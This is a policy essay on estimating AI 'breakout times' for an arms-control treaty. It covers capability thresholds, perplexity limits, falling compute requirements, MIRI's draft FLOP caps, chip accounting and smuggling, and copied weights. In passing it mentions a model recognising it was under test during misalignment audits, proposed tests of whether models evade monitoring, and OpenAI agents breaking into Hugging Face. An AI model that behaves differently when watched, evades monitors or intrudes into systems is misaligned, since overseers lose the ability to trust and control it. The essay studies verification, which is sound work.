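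A model with the same weights can get very different Zero Energy results depending on the time limit. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours. If the institute had stopped every run after one day, it would have cut off at least half of them, and GPT-6 Astra would have appeared to get in only sometimes. With a limit of a few hours, both Astra models would have scored zero.

Repeated attempts raise the odds further. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

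1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The early Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97%. This assumes that a failed attempt does not alert the defenders. That assumption is doubtful for a real network but reasonable for tasks such as designing a molecule on a computer or writing a better training program, where nobody outside sees the failures.

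A finding that a model falls below a threshold holds only for the time, money and tools that the testers used. Even if testers spend generously and use every technique they know, they cannot prove that nobody will find a better one. A violator might therefore cross the threshold without a forbidden training run, by running a permitted model for longer or with better software around it. A breakout estimate that counts only the time needed to train a new model would miss this route.

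### Defences move the dangerous level

Whether a given skill is dangerous also depends on the defences it is used against. OpenAI's definition reflects this by using the word "hardened", because what counts as hardened will change as companies improve their security. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. If they do, it will take a more capable model to cause the same damage next year. A weaker model may be enough if they don't, or if someone discovers a flaw in widely used software.

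In biology, too, faster vaccines or more careful screening of synthetic DNA orders would raise the level of help that an amateur needs. A moving threshold can therefore lengthen a breakout time as well as shorten it, so it is not simply a reason for alarm.

A treaty would ideally follow these changes. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) says that society's resilience to AI and progress in safety research are among the things that could justify relaxing a treaty's limits, but that how to determine whether the risk has fallen far enough is an open problem. Nuclear negotiators never had to solve this problem, because air-raid shelters and missile defences can reduce the harm a bomb does but don't affect how much uranium goes into it.

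Some proposals avoid naming a dangerous level and use a decisive lead over rivals instead, but that moves whenever the rivals do.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that does not depend on choosing particular tasks, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

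Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each small piece of text, called a token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better prediction gives a lower number. The companies usually publish the logarithm of perplexity, which is called the loss.

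Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The measurement therefore doesn't reflect a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), summarises his reasons: one number captures a broad range of abilities and does not top out as benchmarks do, it may give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He also acknowledged weaknesses. *Analysis of limiting pre-training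 perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four: scores are hard to compare between companies, they are far removed from tests that anyone can act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

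The most damaging objection uses OpenAI's own models. 机器之心 lists the models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

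GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point gap between the weakest and the strongest. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at about the same loss. A treaty needs an upper limit on what a model can do, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the argument that a model's loss gives only a rough minimum.

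Kaplan also expects companies to game perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but a company could use subtler methods, such as changing how training winds down or training the model partly towards goals other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a company loses almost nothing by making it look worse. It loses more by hiding ability on a broad index, because it must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

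The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models that went through reinforcement learning together, the score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. If the objection is right, two models with the same abilities could differ in how dangerous they are because their developers trained them differently, and no single measure of ability would show the difference.

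Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports the same main conclusion, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0) on the public version of the index, about 52% as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading closed models, or if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

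The relationship between loss and the capability index also seems to change over time. According to 机器之心, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the perplexity scale. This is the main problem with using perplexity as the threshold in a breakout estimate, because even a perfect measurement of loss would not show what the model could do.

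The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues, who share many of Kaplan's worries, still favour a perplexity limit because it would slow development at least somewhat and could improve with use. They may well be right, since a limit can be worth having to slow development even if it can't be used to tell how far away danger is.

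### Could the parties simply agree on a line?

A critic could reply that the 25 kg threshold is also a convention, since the amount a state needs depends on its designers' skill and how many bombs it wants. Governments adopted a single figure anyway because inspectors needed a fixed amount to measure against. Negotiators could likewise set a maximum score on an AI capability index, or list tasks that no model may perform, and treat anything beyond that limit as a violation, without first agreeing on what makes AI dangerous.

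This is a good reply for legal purposes. A rule needs a line that everyone can recognise, and an arbitrary one often works. Finke points out that when parties choose a condition for relaxing a treaty, conditions that are easier to verify generally reflect the risk less accurately. Parties choosing the limit itself might reasonably accept some inaccuracy to get a line they can check.

But a breakout time also requires that reaching the threshold mean roughly the same thing regardless of who reaches it or when. The significant quantity meets this requirement well enough. Two states that each hold 25 kg of uranium-235 in weapons-grade form are about equally close to a bomb. Having more material never makes a state less dangerous, and 25 kg will be as useful to a bomb designer in ten years as it is now.

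Perplexity fails on all three counts. Models with equal loss differ widely in ability, a model with a higher loss can be more dangerous than one with a lower loss, and the ability that a given loss indicates changes over time. If Ivanov's estimate held under a treaty, models at the permitted perplexity would gain nearly 14 points in two years even with full compliance, about as much as the best open models had been gaining in one year. A cap on training compute would also allow more capable models over time, because developers keep getting more from the same compute. Anthropic has already trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ FLOP.

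A broad capability index is a better measure because it counts the gains from reinforcement learning. But it averages skills that differ greatly in importance, so a model that is good at mathematics could score the same as one that is good at hacking. A test of a specific dangerous task, such as Zero Energy, comes closest to measuring what governments fear. It also gave the least warning, because the result went from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next. What the result means depends on how long testers let the model run and how well real networks are defended.

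Capability tests also give warning late. Inspectors can weigh uranium at every stage of enrichment and calculate how much work remains, but a capability test needs a finished model. By the time a test shows that a model exceeds the limit, the model already exists as a file that its owner can copy. Pachocki's proposal has the advantage that measuring perplexity after pretraining would give somewhat earlier warning, but the most compute-intensive part of the work is usually over by then.

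Negotiators could deal with much of this by setting the threshold well below anything that looks dangerous. That is probably the best available approach, and it resembles the proposals to choose a breakout time first and work back to a permitted level. But they would still need to know how large a margin to leave. With uranium, they can calculate how many weeks a smaller permitted stock would add to the breakout time. They can't convert a ten-point margin on a capability index into time in the same way. That margin might delay one violator by a year and another by only a month, if the second has better methods or runs the permitted model for longer.

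## Measurements of the compute a capability needs

Producing one bomb's worth of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, and it will still take 5,400 SWU in ten years. An AI breakout estimate needs a similar figure, the number of FLOP it takes to train a model that reaches the capability threshold. Even if negotiators agreed on a threshold, that number would keep falling as researchers found better methods and data, by a factor of about six each year according to one recent estimate.

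The 5,060 centrifuges that Iran could run under the 2015 deal would have needed about 13 months to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium. If the enrichment work needed for a bomb had fallen this quickly, the same centrifuges would have needed two months a year later and eleven days a year after that.

Better centrifuges also shorten breakout time, but they do it by raising capacity, and the work needed per bomb stays the same. A state also has to build and install each new machine, so inspectors can count the machines and negotiators can try to ban them. A better training method is mostly software and data, and a developer that has it gets more out of every chip it already owns.

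### How researchers measure the fall

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked how much compute it took each year to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, on a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019, developers could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute AlexNet had needed, which means the requirement fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

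Language models are harder to measure because they improve at many tasks at once, and the best models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This let them compare two models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

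C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and k is how much capability rises with compute. The remaining term, b, captures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models that a developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

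exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer is very sensitive to k, as the results for the separate families show.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Across the three families, the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1 (no fall) and 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. Sixfold is a reasonable middle figure, but a treaty drafter would be unwise to treat it as a constant.

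The same data give a rough idea of what a cap on compute would achieve by itself. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on the combined scale. With training compute held fixed, better methods would still have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On the central figures, a treaty that froze compute but did not restrict research would slow progress by a little under half.

### Anthropic's disclosure

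Companies rarely say how much compute they use, so outside researchers have to estimate it. The statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ FLOP was therefore unusual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally guessed too high and that some of the models had used far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models below that level set new performance records.

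Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, he also thinks that a developer that did not limit its own pace of research might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at half its nominal speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of that size would occupy about 6,300 H100s for a year, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 630.

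These figures cover only the training of a finished model. Developers also use compute for experiments and for generating training data, which is why Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A violator that had to discover its own methods would need compute for all of this, while one that copied published or stolen methods could skip much of it.

The disclosure prompted an exchange on the forum LessWrong about agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that it looked like very bad news for most of them. Plan A, for example, would make new training methods public because its designers expect inspectors to be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training takes less compute than they assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that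 "most" of the year's models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶. If he is right, a covert project aiming for that level would still need thousands of chips. His numbers are guesses, but he is right to separate the strongest models from the rest, because a breakout estimate should use the compute needed for a dangerous model rather than a typical one.

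### Whether small projects get the same gains

The sixfold estimate comes from a period in which leading developers used more compute almost every year. A covert project might have to use the same few chips throughout. It would benefit as much from new methods only if those methods work equally well in small training runs. Ho and colleagues assumed they do, because they lacked the data to test the assumption.

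Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for the innovations they had not tested still brought the total to less than 100-fold.

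Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The main one is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Including the other innovations, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might have been 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

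The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. These models appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM as developers scale them up, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold, which amounts to no yearly improvement. An efficiency rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified training run size and comparison method.

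This total depends on a good deal of extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, far fewer than any frontier model, and a modest error in the slope for LSTMs would change the total substantially. The study also left out reinforcement learning and did not test improvements in data.

Data may matter most for a small project. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP with public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest size, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together these multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The combined figure could be lower, because Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements tend to overlap. A small project would still gain efficiency from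 newer methods and data, but perhaps closer to twofold a year than sixfold.

Two economic analyses disagree about how much this matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual model, in which capability equals algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, is wrong because algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms add nothing once they outgrow the available compute. If that were nearly true, a cap on compute would also cap the benefit of research.

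Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction for scale is small for a large AI company that measures its progress every few months. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about threefold. If the company instead tests the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. The difference is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models. The correction could be much larger for a covert project, which might have only a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute for which the companies developed their methods.

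A violator might get around the problem through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a bigger one and so benefits from compute that someone else has already used. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. The sixfold figure is therefore not a safe upper limit for a violator that can distill today's best models.

### Why MIRI set its limits low

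*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is designed to allow for much of this uncertainty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Countries would also have to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. The 2026 conference version puts the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000.

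These limits are far below the compute that developers now use to train models. Even if Anthropic had trained a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have exceeded the upper limit tenfold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier when it appeared in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using such models after the treaty came into force, and could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

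MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute. According to the paper, limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, but inspectors can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, without waiting for a finished model to test.

The treaty proposal acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's loss will fall as they add compute, but only if methods and data stay the same. Because models in 2025 already seemed close to some dangerous abilities, the proposal sets a limit below the frontier at the time. It also assumes that one or two years would pass before any treaty took effect, by which time a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model.

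MIRI acknowledges that setting the limits so low makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would notice 100,000 chips carrying out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips carrying out one of 10²⁴, and MIRI concedes that they probably could not reliably find a cluster of sixteen chips.

The treaty also restricts research. Developers could use only methods that predate the agreement in monitored runs, and inspectors would flag anything newer. MIRI describes the plan as two gambles. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the old methods and data. The second is that 10²² FLOP is too little even with whatever illicit research produces. An enrichment limit involves no equivalent of the second gamble, because no secret discovery can reduce the separative work required to enrich uranium below what the formula gives.

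### Sixteen chips and the option of waiting

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose a violator has sixteen H100s in a basement and wants to carry out a training run that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, about the size of the largest runs that outsiders had estimated by 2025. At 50% utilization, the chips would together perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the run would take about 1,980 years.

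But the violator does not have to start today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a violator that waits t years and then trains with the methods of that day will finish after

t + 1,980 / gᵗ years

Waiting too little leaves a very long training run, and waiting too long wastes time. The best plans are as follows.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Best wait | Training time | Total |
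|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,980 years | 1,980 years |
| 1.3-fold | 23.8 years | 3.8 years | 28 years |
| 2-fold | 10.4 years | 1.4 years | 12 years |
| 3-fold | 7.0 years | 0.9 years | 8 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 years | 0.6 years | 5 years |

This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a dangerous level, and an effective ban on research would slow the gains. To allow for that slowdown, the table includes an arbitrarily chosen rate of 1.3. The sixfold case also requires a lot of progress. By the time training began, methods would have to be about 3,500 times more efficient and work in a run of only 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about that size from 2012 to 2023, but it took more than twice as long, and compute grew throughout. Sixteen H100s also have only 1,280 GB of memory in total, too little to train the largest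 models by ordinary methods.

The example does show that the number of chips matters little once the work per unit is falling. Ten times as many centrifuges would cut a plant's enrichment time to a tenth, but ten times as many chips would bring the violator's finishing date forward by only 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, or 3.3 years at the twofold rate. In MIRI's calculation, sixteen H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 730 days. That implies twice the speed assumed here, which is possible with less precise arithmetic, but doubling the speed saves less than five months at the sixfold rate.

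An error in the target also has little effect. If the dangerous level were ten times higher than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total at a rate of sixfold a year would again change by only 1.3 years. An error in the rate matters much more, since the totals at twofold and sixfold a year differ by seven years. Most of the argument would therefore be about the speed of research, which inspectors cannot determine by counting, rather than about the number and quality of machines, as it is with nuclear centrifuges.

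This is a strong argument for MIRI's restrictions on research. In the table, slowing the gains from sixfold to 1.3-fold adds more than twenty years, far more than any realistic cut in the number of chips could. But the restriction has to bind the violator too. A secret team might continue the research or keep banned methods in reserve, and the number of chips it could seize might grow during a pause.

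### Lowering the limits in time

Negotiators can reply that if the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves, they can halve the limit. MIRI's treaty allows such changes, and companies have already proposed one in national law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has, since June 2026, recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish said that because the rules relied on the higher figure, they did not cover the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

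Lowering the treaty's limit would work for a while. If the compute needed for a capability fell sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year to keep that capability out of reach. After about two years and seven months, the limit would reach 10²², which MIRI chose as a level that hobbyists and other ordinary users would not cross by accident. If the compute needed fell twofold a year, the limit would take more than six and a half years to reach 10²². Below that level, the treaty would start to interfere with ordinary computing.

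The limit on chips would sooner become too low to verify. If negotiators cut it in proportion, sixteen H100s would become fewer than three after a year at the sixfold rate, and inspectors already could not reliably find sixteen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which uses an older estimate of threefold a year, concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or a great deal from the start. It adds that the compute a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year. Starting with a low limit, as MIRI does, delays the first revision but puts the limit closer to the lowest level inspectors could verify.

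They would also need to know the rate in time to act on it. Suppose they lower the limit as if compute needs were falling twofold a year when the real rate is sixfold. After two years the limit is nine times too high. If they make the opposite mistake, the limit is nine times too low and bans a lot of harmless work.

Ho and colleagues used simulated benchmark scores to test how quickly their method would detect a change in the pace of progress. With moderate noise and every model speeding up together, it detected a doubling within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no change. When they applied the method to real scores, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in spring 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for declaring an acceleration. The method also depends on a steady supply of public test results. Under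 a working treaty there would be few new frontier models to test, and a covert project would not publish its scores.

OpenAI's figures show how long outsiders can wait for the relevant data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) traces the recent faster fall in the company's loss to February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the measurements until November. More compute and better methods both lower loss, so this change does not translate directly into a rate of algorithmic progress. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would have fallen nearly fourfold in the nine months before anyone outside the company could see the change.

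## Which inputs to AI can be counted

Inspectors could cope more easily with a falling compute requirement if they knew how many chips and which models and training methods a violator started with. They can usually account for uranium, because any that leaves one place has to turn up in another. Much the same is true of chips, but not of trained models and training methods, which many others can acquire without the first owner losing anything.

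### How inspectors balance the books on uranium

Nuclear inspectors check an account for each facility, much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. The operator starts from a measured quantity, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and measures again at the end of the period. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

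Suppose an enrichment plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 6,000 kg and ships 5,500 kg. It should have 1,500 kg left. If inspectors find 1,480 kg, then 20 kg is unaccounted for, but some of it may be stuck in the pipes, and no scale is exact. The agency expects a standard error of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant closes its accounts, or about 12 kg here, so a 20 kg gap would not prove anything. The operator would have to explain a gap of 200 kg.

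The method works less well in plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, where the expected error is 1%. A plant that handled 800 kg of plutonium between two counts would have an error of about 8 kg, which is the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras, so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened or moved a container since the last count.

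The agency expects the difference to be zero for separate objects, such as fuel assemblies, and inspectors should look into any other result. AI chips are also separate objects, so they ought to be easier to account for than uranium gas.

### The supply of new chips

Chips are also harder to make in secret than centrifuges. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain with very few companies at its critical points. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production by closing a handful of plants.

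Koopmanschap and Barten think that, today, this would be enough to control new chips and nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. They consider only technical feasibility and leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Even so, this is one of the areas where the nuclear reasoning applies best to AI.

Existing chips are harder to count, but any account must start with them. Of roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house the chips for only about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Fewer chips should be unaccounted for at the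 start of a treaty, because owners would declare what they have and inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records.

Satellites can help locate AI chips, but mainly at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. 10,000 H100s running at half their nominal speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, which is 160 times the upper limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty.

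### What smuggling does to the count

American export controls test how well outsiders can count chips that buyers want to hide. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

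Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The first counts chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. Researchers added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for allegations that might be false and for undetected smuggling. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the alleged total.

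The adjustment for unnoticed smuggling causes most of the uncertainty, because the share detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%. After allowing for doubtful allegations, the method gives a median of about 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use these sellers. Because both numbers are uncertain, the resulting range is even wider, with a median of about 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

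The two methods gave very similar estimates from largely different evidence, which is reassuring. But Epoch AI combined them by averaging simulated results from each, which it acknowledges narrows the interval, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the headline range. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with this one, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's estimate and Epoch AI modelled its second method on the same work.

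The Megaspeed case shows that material accountancy can work for chips. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the kind of discrepancy a nuclear inspector would investigate. It doesn't establish where the chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

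The Supermicro case shows how a smuggler might defeat a count. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that three people used false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that there were allegedly thousands of these non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly diverted about $510 million of servers in three weeks in spring 2025. An inspector could expose a dummy by switching it on, just as nuclear inspectors measure the contents of a container instead of trusting its label. But this takes longer than counting boxes, and it exposes dummies only at the sites that someone inspects.

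The effect of uncertainty about smuggled chips on a breakout estimate depends on what the estimate is for. By Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Adding smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million. If China left a treaty openly and used everything it had, the uncertainty about smuggling would change the available compute by less than a factor of two.

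The uncertainty is much greater for a secret project, which would use chips that other countries had failed to count. Smuggled chips are an obvious source, but not all of them would be hidden, because selling them is legal inside China and the government could order their owners to declare them. The other parties would then have to judge whether the declaration was complete, and a figure of 300,000 chips would look as plausible as 1.5 million.

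The table shows how long a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take at half the chips' nominal speed. No single project could gather and connect every smuggled chip, so the last column is based on a project getting 1% of them, a share chosen only for illustration.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Run on all of them | Run on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 40 days | 11 years |
| 660,000 (median) | 18 days | 4.8 years |
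| 1.6 million (high) | 7 days | 2 years |

A violator with 1% of the chips could have a breakout time of anywhere from two to eleven years. It could shorten that time and narrow the range by waiting for better methods before starting to train. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the best plan would take between 1.3 and 2.2 years. The remaining uncertainty is nearly a year, about as long as the warning time that American negotiators wanted from the Iran deal.

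### Weights and methods can be copied

If a thief takes 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for a bomb, the owner has 25 kg less, and an inspector's accounts can show the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so accounts of that kind would still balance, and the owner might never learn of the theft. A copy of a model with a trillion weights would also fit on a portable drive, since it takes up one or two terabytes when each weight is stored in one or two bytes.

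A theft usually helps one party, but a leak or a deliberate release helps everyone who has the chips to run the model. Suppose three countries would need one, two and three years to train a forbidden model by themselves. If someone posts its weights online, all three can have it as soon as they download the file. If the published model is just below the threshold, each country has only the last step left. In both cases, every published breakout estimate becomes wrong on the same day, including estimates for countries that had nothing to do with the release. Nothing in the nuclear case shortens every country's breakout time at once.

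It is also hard for a government to prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, even when it has. A state that gives up enriched uranium can dilute it in front of inspectors, who measure the result and compare it with the earlier stock. Inspectors could watch an operator wipe a drive, but they would learn only that the copy on it was gone. They could not tell how many other copies existed, because making a copy uses up nothing that they could have measured.

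Training methods are even harder to account for, because a researcher can remember the main idea of one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check that developers are not using forbidden methods. The checks work only on monitored chips, so they cannot stop a team from inventing a method in a small secret data centre and using it there. They could still keep new methods off the largest clusters, which would all be monitored under most plausible agreements.

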